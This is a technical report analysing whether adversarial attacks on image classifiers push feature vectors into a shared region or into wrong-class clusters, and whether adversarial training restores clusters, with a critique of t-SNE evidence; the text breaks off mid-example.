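# Feature Geometry and Adversarial Vulnerability: Do Attacked Inputs Collapse into One Region, and Does Robust Training Restore Class Clusters?

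## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A change too faint for a person to notice can move such a network from a correct answer to a confident wrong one. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some explanations involve the network's feature vectors, the lists of numbers into which it turns a picture before it names a class. According to one, the feature vectors of ordinary pictures form one cluster per class, an attack pushes them out of these clusters into a narrow region that many classes share, and robust training brings the clusters back. *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang,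 Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar manifold interpretation of its own defence.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example of an attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint pattern of noise, the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look alike to people. (*Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the pictures with these figures.) The noise changed the input values by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image encoding can record. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), a standard PNG file could not store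 this change.

Random noise of that size does almost nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues instead moved each input value in whichever direction would increase the network's error. Their explanation of why this works doesn't involve clusters. If a single linear unit has n weights of average size m, moving each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the unit's output by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007 the output shifts by about 10.5. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the output would typically shift by about 0.03.

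The weakness seen in the networks of 2014 persists in newer models. In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues reported in *One Attack to Fool Them All* that small image perturbations misled ten leading commercial models that process both pictures and text, with an average success rate of 77.1%.

### From pixels to a class

All of a classifier's layers except the last turn the input x into a feature vector h(x), the activations of the penultimate layer. This vector typically has a few hundred entries, say 512. The last layer is linear. For each class c, it has a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and it computes the score $w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

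Because the last layer is linear, flat boundaries divide feature space into one region per class. A perturbation that changes the prediction must therefore move the feature vector across one of these boundaries. In every successful attack, the attacked features (feature vectors of perturbed images) have left the region that contained the clean features (feature vectors of the same images before perturbation), so this part of the hypothesis is true by definition. Experiments are needed to determine where the attacked features end up and whether their location explains anything.

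### Attacks as optimisation problems

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make a loss L(θ, x, y) small, where y is the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes x. A non-targeted attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes the loss on the correct label as large as possible:

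$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

A targeted attack picks a wrong label t and makes the loss on that label as small as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, t).$$

The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single input value, so every pixel may change by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is Euclidean length. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) gives the older definition, in which the attacker seeks the smallest δ that changes the label. Such an attack can stop once the prediction changes, whereas an attack that maximises loss continues until its budget or its steps run out, so the two may move features to different places.

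Nobody can solve these problems exactly for a large network, so attackers follow the gradient. The panda perturbation took one step, $\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) treats the targeted version as one step of gradient descent on the loss for label t, which amounts to the same step with a minus sign and t in place of y. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the budget:

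$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the pulling back. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used common settings for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes: an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. Attacks of both kinds can reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network to 0%.

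In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points around the same image. The runs ended at almost the same loss, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. One image therefore has many different worst perturbations in input space, which matters for any claim that attacks lead to a single place. The loss values do not determine whether the feature vectors of these perturbed images also lie apart.

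### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues put the defence and the attack into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the non-targeted attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked image with its correct label. Old perturbations become less effective as the network changes, so new ones are computed against the current parameters. This procedure is called adversarial training and is the main form of robust training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mix of clean images and one-step attacks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network's error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. TRADES, a widely used variant, minimizes the loss on the clean image plus a penalty for any difference between the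 predictions on the clean and attacked images.

Researchers measure the result by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their strongest attack. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust of 98 published CIFAR-10 networks reaches 75.28% for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images, and that the average robust accuracy of the 98 is 53.44%. Even the best of these networks misclassifies about a quarter of its inputs under attack, so any picture that shows all its attacked features in the right clusters leaves out these errors.

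### The data manifold and the arrangement of features

A manifold is a curved set of low dimension inside a space of higher dimension. The surface of the Earth, for example, sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Images may also lie near manifolds. A 224-by-224 colour picture is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, where almost every point looks like static. Serban and colleagues use handwritten digits to explain the usual assumption, which is that the pictures of each digit lie near their own manifold. Moving along that manifold turns or shifts the digit, and moving to another manifold changes which digit it is. Manifold learning methods estimate such a set from sample points, or draw it in few dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together.

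In much of the literature on adversarial examples, "the manifold" means this set of natural inputs. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) models the data as one low-dimensional manifold per class and uses "codimension" for the difference between the dimension of the surrounding space and that of the manifold. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) also works in input space. It distinguishes on-manifold directions, along which the data vary a lot, from off-manifold directions, along which they vary little. Its high- and low-variance "features" are these directions in the data, not activations of a network.

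The clusters in the hypothesis are distinct from the data manifold. They consist of feature vectors, so their shape depends on the network as well as on the images, and retraining the network moves them without changing the manifold. Whether an image lies on the manifold also doesn't determine whether its feature vector lies in a cluster. The perturbed panda picture may well lie off the manifold, since no camera would produce that noise, but its feature vector may still sit in the middle of the gibbon cluster. A natural photograph of a half-hidden animal lies on the manifold, but its feature vector may fall between clusters. Inferring "attacks scatter the feature clusters" from "attacks leave the data manifold" therefore requires an argument about h, the map that connects the two spaces. The literature often treats the two claims as one and omits that argument.

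### Neural collapse

In 2020 Papyan and colleagues found that clean feature clusters take on a very regular form if training continues well past the point where the network classifies every training image correctly. They named this neural collapse. Write $\mu_c$ for the class mean, the average feature vector of the training images of class c, and $\mu_G$ for the average over all classes. Su and colleagues give the definition in four parts:

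- NC1: every feature vector of class c approaches $\mu_c$, so the spread within each class shrinks to zero.
- NC2: the centred means $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approach equal lengths, and the angle between any two of them approaches the same value.
- NC3: each last-layer weight vector $w_c$ comes to point in the same direction as its centred mean.
- NC4: the network's prediction comes to agree with a simpler rule, which picks the class whose mean lies nearest.

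A short calculation gives the angle in NC2. Scale the C centred means to length 1 and suppose that every pair has the same cosine, q. With equally many images per class and means of equal length, the scaled vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length is C + C(C−1)q, which gives

$$q = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

The pairwise cosines between C unit vectors cannot all be lower than −1/(C−1), because the squared length of the vectors' sum cannot be negative. At this limit, the class means form the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. With ten classes the cosine is −1/9 and the angle between means is about 96 degrees. With a hundred classes the angle is 90.6 degrees, so the means are almost perpendicular. This geometry describes training images. Su and colleagues confirmed earlier reports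 that standard networks do not reach neural collapse on test images.

The word "collapse" has two opposite meanings in this subject. In neural collapse, the features of each class shrink to a single point, and the points for different classes are as far apart as possible, which makes classification easy. Under the hypothesis, attacks crowd the features of different classes into one small region where they mix, which ruins classification. This report calls this shared-region collapse.

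Attacked features may instead move from their own class's cluster into the cluster of a wrong class, which Su and colleagues call cluster leaping. Measurements based only on class averages can mistake this for shared-region collapse. Suppose ten class means form a perfect simplex, and an attack sends the images of each class in equal shares to the other nine class means. The average attacked feature vector of class c, measured from the global mean, is then $-(\mu_c-\mu_G)/9$. Grouped by true label, the averages lie at a ninth of their former distance from the global mean, although no individual feature vector lies near it.

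### Four claims

The hypothesis bundles four claims, and each can fail while others hold.

**Clean features cluster by class.** This means that feature vectors lie much closer to others of their own class than to those of other classes, even for images outside the training set. High accuracy does not establish this, because flat boundaries can also separate classes that are stretched into long bands lying side by side. The claim would be doubtful if distances within classes were about as large as distances between them, or if the nearest-mean rule did far worse than the network on test images.

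**Attacked features crowd into a narrow region that many classes share.** This hypothesis requires that the true classes mix and that the feature vectors are less spread out overall than clean ones. It would be refuted if attacked features scattered widely. Cluster leaping would also refute it, because leaping mixes the classes but leaves the features spread over as many clusters as there are predicted labels. If an experimenter targets the label "cat" for every image, the attacked features may well gather around the cat cluster simply because of that choice. Crowding therefore supports the hypothesis only if it also appears when the targets vary or when the attack has no target.

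**Robust training restores the clusters.** This claim is also partly true by construction. When a robust network classifies an attacked image correctly, the image's feature vector lies on the correct side of every boundary, so robust accuracy alone guarantees some sorting by class. "Restores" must therefore also mean that attacked features return close to the mean of their true class, even under attacks not used in training. It would count against the claim if a network had high robust accuracy but its attacked features were spread loosely within their class regions, or if clusters appeared under a weak attack but disappeared under a stronger one.

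**The geometry causes the vulnerability.** This claim is the hardest of the four to test because the attack itself produces the arrangement of attacked features. Distances between clusters are also hard to interpret. Multiplying every feature vector by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten puts the clusters ten times as far apart without changing any prediction, on clean or attacked images. The distance between clusters can therefore matter only relative to how far a perturbation of size ε can move a feature vector, which a map of the clusters does not show.

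Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to the near-linear response of networks to their inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes it to patterns in the data that predict the label but flip under tiny perturbations. If either rival account is right, the displaced features are a symptom of the vulnerability rather than its cause. Su and colleagues point out that early work on neural collapse credited it with making networks more robust, which is hard to reconcile with networks not being robust by default. The most direct test of causation is to change the arrangement of the features while holding the rest of the training fixed, then measure robust accuracy under a strong attack. The causal claim loses its support if tight, well-separated clusters of clean inputs don't improve robust accuracy, or if a network withstands the attack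 without them.

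## Two-dimensional maps of clean and attacked features

Feature vectors with 512 dimensions cannot be plotted directly, so much of the published support for the hypothesis consists of two-dimensional maps in which each dot represents one image's feature vector. Most of these maps use t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008. Researchers have also mapped the features of attacked pathology encoders with UMAP, a related method, and with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects points onto the directions along which they vary most.

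### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

t-SNE tries to put points that are neighbours in feature space next to each other on the page. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure. It starts by turning distances into neighbour probabilities. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between the points $x_i$ and $x_j$. Seen from $x_i$, the probability that $x_j$ is its neighbour is

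$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user sets one number, the perplexity ρ, and the algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of the probabilities around $x_i$ equals $\log_2 \rho$ bits. A distribution over ρ equally likely neighbours has this entropy, so the perplexity is an effective number of neighbours.

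Because t-SNE adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ for each point, the width of a patch on its map is a poor guide to the width of the region in feature space. If a cluster shrinks to a tenth of its size, and its points have almost all their probable neighbours inside it, each $\sigma_i$ also shrinks tenfold, so the probabilities and the map hardly change.

Next, the algorithm averages the two directions, $P_{ij} = (P_{j|i}+P_{i|j})/2n$ for n points, and computes a matching quantity for the dots $y_i$ on the map:

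$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

This function has a heavy tail, meaning it falls off slowly with distance. With σ = 1, the Gaussian weight in the first formula drops to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of about 3, while the weight on the map takes a distance of about 10 to drop that far. Dots must therefore be much further apart to represent the same dissimilarity, which opens white space between groups.

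Finally, gradient descent moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}.$$

The loss is large when true neighbours (large P) lie far apart on the map (small Q). Pairs that are not neighbours have P close to zero and contribute almost nothing to the loss directly, so the distance between two groups on the map carries little information. The loss also has many local minima, so different starting layouts can produce different maps.

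UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in 2018, links each point only to its nearest neighbours. It subtracts the distance to the point's closest neighbour before computing the weight of each link, then lays out the map by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. Unlike t-SNE, it does not normalise the weights over all pairs.

### Meta Invariance Defense and its plots

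The hypothesis closely follows the words that Zhang and colleagues use for their own t-SNE plots. Their defence, Meta Invariance Defense (MID), has a teacher network and a student network. They train the teacher on clean images to classify each image and also to reconstruct it from its feature vector through a decoder. They then freeze the teacher and train a student encoder on attacked images with three losses:

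- The student's features for an attacked image should match the teacher's features for the clean original.
- If the decoder turns the student's features back into an image and the teacher encodes that image again, the result should also match the teacher's features for the original.
- The teacher's last layer, applied to the student's features, should give the correct label.

The training attacks are targeted and non-targeted versions of PGD and of MIM, a similar attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps. Each round makes a trial update to the student using all but one of these attacks. Training then minimises the loss on those attacks plus the updated student's loss on the omitted attack. This is meant to make the student robust to attacks not used in training.

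The plots compare MID with an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the ordinary network, clean features form one cluster per class. Its features look randomly distributed under non-targeted attack and "crowded in a narrow neighborhood" under targeted attack. With MID, the features form clusters under both kinds of attack.

The narrow region in the original description therefore appears only under targeted attacks. For non-targeted attacks, the same plots suggest that features scatter, which would count against collapse into a shared region. Features crowd together under targeted attacks because Zhang and colleagues picked one target label at random and aimed all the images at it. The ordinary network's accuracy under targeted PGD was 10.23%, about the share of test images that already had that label, so nearly every feature vector ended up in the target class's region.

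The reappearance of clusters is also weak evidence, because two of MID's three losses train the student to copy the teacher's clean features. Those two losses contributed little robustness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, including them raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four strong attacks, from 52.04% to 53.29%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 66.81% to 64.48%.

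The attacks in the plots may also not have been aimed at MID. One passage describes the attacked test images as generated on the teacher and then held fixed. Another describes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network, as made directly on the target network. The accuracies fit the first description better. MID classifies 64.48% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 69.88% under non-targeted PGD and only 41.63% under a single gradient-sign step. An attack that maximises the loss of the network under test should lower its accuracy, and PGD, which takes many steps, should lower it more than a single step does. The default budget was 0.3, which on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is almost ten times the usual 8/255, so a white-box attack on MID should have reduced its accuracy drastically.

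When Zhang and colleagues retrained MID without targeted attacks, its CIFAR-10 accuracy under targeted PGD fell from 66.47% to 25.01%. This suggests that MID's ability to restore features to their proper place depends heavily on training with the same kind of attack, rather than being general.

### Is the loss gradient perpendicular to the manifold?

Zhang and colleagues explain their plots geometrically. They reason that lower entropy means a tighter manifold, so the entropy gradient corresponds to the manifold's normal vector, the direction perpendicular to it. In their account, a gradient-based attack pushes a sample off the manifold by the fastest route, and MID pulls it back.

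There is a true statement close to this one. The gradient of a loss is perpendicular to the loss's level set, the set of inputs on which it takes the same value. For the gradient to be perpendicular to the data manifold as well, the loss must stay constant, to first order, as an image moves along the manifold:

$$\nabla_x L \cdot v = 0 \quad \text{for every direction } v \text{ along the manifold.}$$

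This would hold if the network had the same loss on every natural image of a class, but some are harder than others. Rotating a digit or partly hiding an animal changes the loss, so the gradient has a component along the manifold.

Even where a perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the manifold of natural images, that can't be what makes it adversarial. A manifold has a single normal line at each point only if it has one dimension fewer than the space around it, like the curve that Zhang and colleagues draw on a plane. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so if natural images formed a 50-dimensional manifold, 3,022 dimensions would be perpendicular to it. A random direction would then have, on average, only 1.6% of its squared length along the manifold. Random noise would therefore be almost perpendicular to the manifold too, but noise of this size is nearly harmless.

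Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacks follow the sign of the gradient rather than the gradient itself. If the gradient's entries have a Gaussian distribution, the sign vector points about 37 degrees away from the gradient. The first step also moves the image, so later gradients are perpendicular to other level sets.

A bigger gap lies between pixels, where the attacker takes the gradient, and features. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the feature map h at the image. A small step of size η along the image gradient moves the feature vector by approximately

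$$\eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla_h L.$$

This displacement points along the feature-space gradient only if $JJ^{\top}$ scales that gradient without changing its direction, and ordinary training does not ensure this. So a perpendicular exit in pixel space does not imply one in feature space.

Low entropy does not guarantee a tight manifold for features either. The class probabilities depend only on differences between the class scores, and because the last layer is linear, with ten classes these differences depend on at most nine directions in feature space. In a feature space of 512 dimensions, a feature vector can move along the other 503 without changing the loss, so a class can have a very low loss and still be widely spread.

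Without assuming a manifold, we can still make the weaker claim that the attack increases the loss on the correct label and that MID's training pulls attacked features towards clean ones.

### Maps from other studies

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked all 1,000 deer images in the CIFAR-10 test set with non-targeted PGD and mapped the attacked features, coloured by the wrong class the network predicted. In an ordinary network, the deer split into separate groups, one for each wrong class, with wide gaps between them. A second map shows clean birds, clean trucks, and attacked trucks that the network took for birds. The attacked trucks lie in the middle of the bird cluster. Both maps suggest that attacked features move into the cluster of the wrongly predicted class rather than collapse into one region shared by all attacked inputs. However,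 the truck map could hardly have shown anything else, because it leaves out attacked trucks that the network did not take for birds.

Adversarial training reduced this movement but did not eliminate it. Most of the misclassified trucks still lay among the birds, both with standard adversarial training and with adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which adds a penalty when a model scores a clean image and its attacked version differently. Mao and colleagues used these maps to motivate metric learning, which trains a model to adjust the distances between features.

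Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They mapped the features of attacked images of horses or trucks alongside those of clean images from all ten classes. In the ordinary network, the attacked features lay far from their own class and among the other classes, grouped by predicted label. With adversarial training, many of them lay with their own class, but those from successful attacks were still grouped by the wrong label.

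Other researchers report overlap between classes. *Between-Class Adversarial Training for Improving Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification* (Wang, Jin and Wu, 2023) includes maps of an ordinary network in which clean features group by true class. The attacked features of one true class occupy several areas, and different true classes share an area. The classes still overlap significantly after standard adversarial training. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that attacked features join the wrong classes in an ordinary network. In networks trained with standard adversarial training, ALP or TRADES, the paper reports that clean features are fairly well grouped, but attacked features overlap heavily between classes.

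*Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence against the claim that robust training restores class clusters. In its maps of ordinarily trained networks, the features of clean images form neat clusters, and the features of attacked images lie far from them. In adversarially trained networks, features of the same class don't cluster and different classes aren't well separated, even for clean images.

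| Study | Attack | Colours stand for | Clean and attacked features on one map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Targeted and non-targeted, several methods | Class | No, separate panels |
| Mao and colleagues | Non-targeted PGD | Predicted class of attacked images | Yes |
| Wang, Deng and colleagues | PGD | True class of clean images on one map, predicted class of attacked images on another | Yes |
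| Wang, Jin and Wu | PGD, budgets up to 8/255 | True class | Not in the comparison of training methods, which maps attacked features only |
| Hou and colleagues | One-step attack, iterated attack and PGD, budget 0.031 | True class | No, separate panels |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, budget 8/255 | True class | Yes |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the points are coloured. Suppose every attacked image leaps into the cluster of a wrong class. The map shows ten clean patches when the points are coloured by predicted label, but the patches have mixed colours and look like overlap when the points are coloured by true label. Overlap of true labels is therefore compatible with both cluster leaping and collapse into a shared region. It is also unavoidable in a network that misclassifies half of its attacked inputs, as many adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks do.

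Classes can also look well separated on a map when the network misclassifies many images. Hou and colleagues describe the class separation in their own defended network as almost perfect on maps of both clean and attacked images, yet that network misclassifies 28.4% of CIFAR-10 test images under PGD.

Fitting a map to clean and attacked features together can also change the result. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019) first fitted t-SNE to features of clean handwritten digits and then added the attacked ones, which mixed with the clean digits. The attacked digits separated from the clean ones when they fitted the map to both together. They took this separation as support for the view that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. But the network and its features were the same in both cases, so a reader's conclusion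 could depend on which map they saw.

### The proof that t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Bergam and colleagues measure clustering with the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A dataset's score is the average over its points. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they are barely separated.

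Their main theorem is that, for any dataset divided into clusters and any ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity but a silhouette score only ε times as large. As a corollary, a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from a dataset with any score between 0 and 1.

This follows from the first formula, because adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. For example, two clusters in which all distances are 1 within a cluster and 3 between clusters have a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score drops to 0.04, but the t-SNE map doesn't change.

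Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor's map was essentially indistinguishable from the original map, although the clusters in the impostor data were far weaker.

Something similar can happen without deliberate construction. Independent noise of variance s² in each of D dimensions adds about 2Ds² to every squared distance. If feature vectors contain much of this noise, t-SNE hides most of it, and classes look tighter on the map than they are. This can be useful for filtering out noise, but it is a problem for judging how tight the clusters are. The theorem shows that we cannot infer the strength of the separation from the map. It does not show that any particular published map is wrong, because an exact impostor may need almost as many dimensions as there are points.

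t-SNE can also produce very different maps from datasets with nearly identical distances. Any two maps it can produce for a given number of points can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and got strikingly different maps. In high-dimensional data, all pairwise distances are often nearly equal, as they were in this example.

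Adding a single point to a dataset can make its clusters disappear from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added a "poison point" at the overall mean, the clusters vanished from the t-SNE map but remained visible in the PCA map. In so many dimensions, the squared distance from a point to the mean is only about half the squared distance between two points, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. They also prove that, for perplexity 1, one added point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of at least 0.42 indistinguishable from one with no clusters. In a joint t-SNE map of clean and attacked features, attacked features near the overall mean could therefore break up the clean clusters even if the clean feature vectors stayed the same.

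t-SNE can hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that a final t-SNE map cannot place a point much further from the rest than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, however remote the point is in the data. In practice the limit is far tighter, and remote points often end up inside the clusters. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the ordinary ones, while t-SNE mixed them together. The attacked trucks in the middle of the bird cluster could in principle also lie well outside the range of natural birds and appear among them because birds are their nearest neighbours.

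UMAP shares some of these weaknesses, though the evidence is only experimental because the theorems concern t-SNE. In preliminary experiments, Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP produced similar clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, though in different positions, and that it was as unstable as t-SNE when all distances were nearly equal. A single poison point disturbed UMAP less than it disturbed t-SNE, but several could change the shapes of UMAP's clusters considerably.

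### Reading neighbours and distances from a map

The impostor datasets preserve the order of the distances in the originals, so if $x_j$ is closer to $x_i$ than $x_k$ is, that remains true in the impostor. A t-SNE map is therefore better evidence about which points are neighbours than about how far apart they are. It can support the claim that attacked deer lie among other images with the same wrong prediction, but it cannot establish that attacked features form a narrow or tight group, or that they lie far from the clean features, because those claims are about distance.

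Claims about neighbours still need to be checked in the full feature space. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Snoeck and colleagues that every method for drawing data in a fixed, small number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all datasets. Wang, Deng and colleagues checked neighbours in the full space by replacing the last layer with a vote among the 50 nearest neighbours in the penultimate layer. For a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, the vote correctly classified 87.1% of clean images and 47.5% of PGD-attacked images, compared with 86.2% and 45.6% for the network's own last layer.

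These figures also limit what we can conclude from the overlapping maps. Li and colleagues saw poor clusters in adversarially trained networks even for clean images, yet in a network of the same general kind, a vote among a clean image's neighbours usually gives the right class. t-SNE can miss clusters, and in 2021 Yang and colleagues collected real datasets that are well clustered but do not look it on a t-SNE map. The vote does not measure how tight the clusters are, since an image's 50 neighbours can belong to the right class whether they are close or distant. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the vote was right for only 36.6% of clean images, against 42.3% for the last layer, so the agreement does not hold on every dataset.

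## Where each kind of attack should send features, derived from its objective

The maps don't show how far attacked features move or where they end up. We can derive part of the answer from the attack's objective: because a classifier's last layer is linear, we can calculate the exact direction in which each kind of attack pushes a feature vector.

### The push on the feature vector

Write $z_j = w_j\cdot h + b_j$ for the score of class j and $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$ for its probability. The cross-entropy loss on the correct label y is

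$$L_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The first term has gradient $-w_y$ with respect to h, and the second has gradient $\sum_j p_j w_j$. Since the probabilities sum to 1,

$$\nabla_h L_y = \sum_j p_j\,(w_j - w_y).$$

A non-targeted attack increases this loss, so it pushes h towards the rivals' weight vectors and away from the correct one, with each rival weighted by its current probability. A targeted attack decreases the loss on its chosen label t, so its push is

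$$-\nabla_h L_t = \sum_j p_j\,(w_t - w_j).$$

The non-targeted push is weak at the start, because a network that assigns probability 0.999 to the right class leaves only 0.001 for all the rival classes together. The push grows as the attack succeeds. Once $p_y$ is close to zero and one rival class k has most of the probability, the push is close to $w_k - w_y$, and it stays there until the attack runs out of budget or steps. The targeted push starts close to $w_t - w_y$ and shrinks to zero as $p_t$ approaches 1.

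Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) derived the targeted expression in *Logit Margin Matters* and observed it shrink during attacks. They ran targeted attacks on 50 images against a ResNet-50 and tracked the margin, the gap between the target's score and its rivals' scores. The margin rose sharply in the first few steps, then levelled off at around 10. With two classes, a margin of 10 gives the other class a probability of about 0.00005, so the push is almost zero. When they maximised the target's score alone, which gives the constant push $w_t$, the margin kept growing.

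PGD complicates this a little, because it takes the sign of the gradient or rescales it to a fixed length. Its steps stay the same size as the gradient shrinks, until rounding errors swamp the gradient. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this problem at the start of a non-targeted attack. One published CIFAR-10 defence produced such large scores that almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD failed. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack work. On a map, the attacked features of such a network would stay in their own class clusters only because the attack had failed to move them.

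A targeted attack minimises the same loss on label t that training minimised for real images of class t, so the gradients become small at similar scores in both cases. Attacked features should therefore end up near the real features of class t, at least in the directions that affect the scores, since the objective doesn't constrain the others.

For a non-targeted attack, the formula favours whichever rival is already ahead. Suppose the weight vectors have length 1 and form a simplex, so that every pair has cosine $-1/(C-1)$. A small step η along the non-targeted push then raises the score of rival k by

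$$\eta\,p_k\,\frac{C}{C-1}.$$

The leading rival gains most, which increases its probability and its share of the next step. Only an exact tie between all the rivals would send the feature vector along $-w_y$, away from its own class and towards no other in particular. So the objective predicts cluster leaping, with different images moving to different rivals. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) similarly describes a non-targeted attack as in effect a targeted attack on the easiest label.

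### What the network does to these directions

Attackers can move h only by changing the image, so a push g on h becomes, to first order, the displacement $\eta JJ^\top g$, where J is again the feature map's Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) compares this with direct control of the features, where the best move from class y to class k runs straight along $w_k - w_y$ because sideways movement doesn't change the difference between the two scores. An attacker who controls only the pixels may only be able to approximate that move.

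$JJ^\top$ can't reverse a push $g$, since $g\cdot JJ^\top g = \|J^\top g\|^2$ is never negative, but it can change its direction a lot. Suppose $J$ stretches one direction tenfold and leaves a perpendicular direction unchanged. $JJ^\top$ then multiplies the first component of a push by 100 and leaves the second unchanged. The pushes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but they become (100, 1) and (100, −1), which are about one degree apart.

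Real crowding could arise if the same few directions dominated J for images of every class, because attacks with quite different aims would then move features nearly in parallel. Images do seem to share some of these directions, since *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses the directions that such Jacobians stretch most to build single perturbations that work on many images. We can't tell from the objective alone how strong the effect is.

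Roth and colleagues found some support for the straight-line picture. When they gradually scaled up a successful perturbation, the feature vector moved along $w_k - w_y$ at a nearly constant rate over a relevant range. This result covers one component of the movement and gives little information about the rest. *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) notes that the actual displacement can differ from the first-order prediction given by J, because the feature map curves.

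### A worked example: contraction, leaping and overshoot

Take a network that has reached neural collapse. Measured from the global mean, each class mean is $r\,w_c$, where the unit vectors $w_c$ form a simplex. Set the constants $b_c$ to zero, and let an attack move a feature vector in a straight line from its own class mean towards the mean of a rival k:

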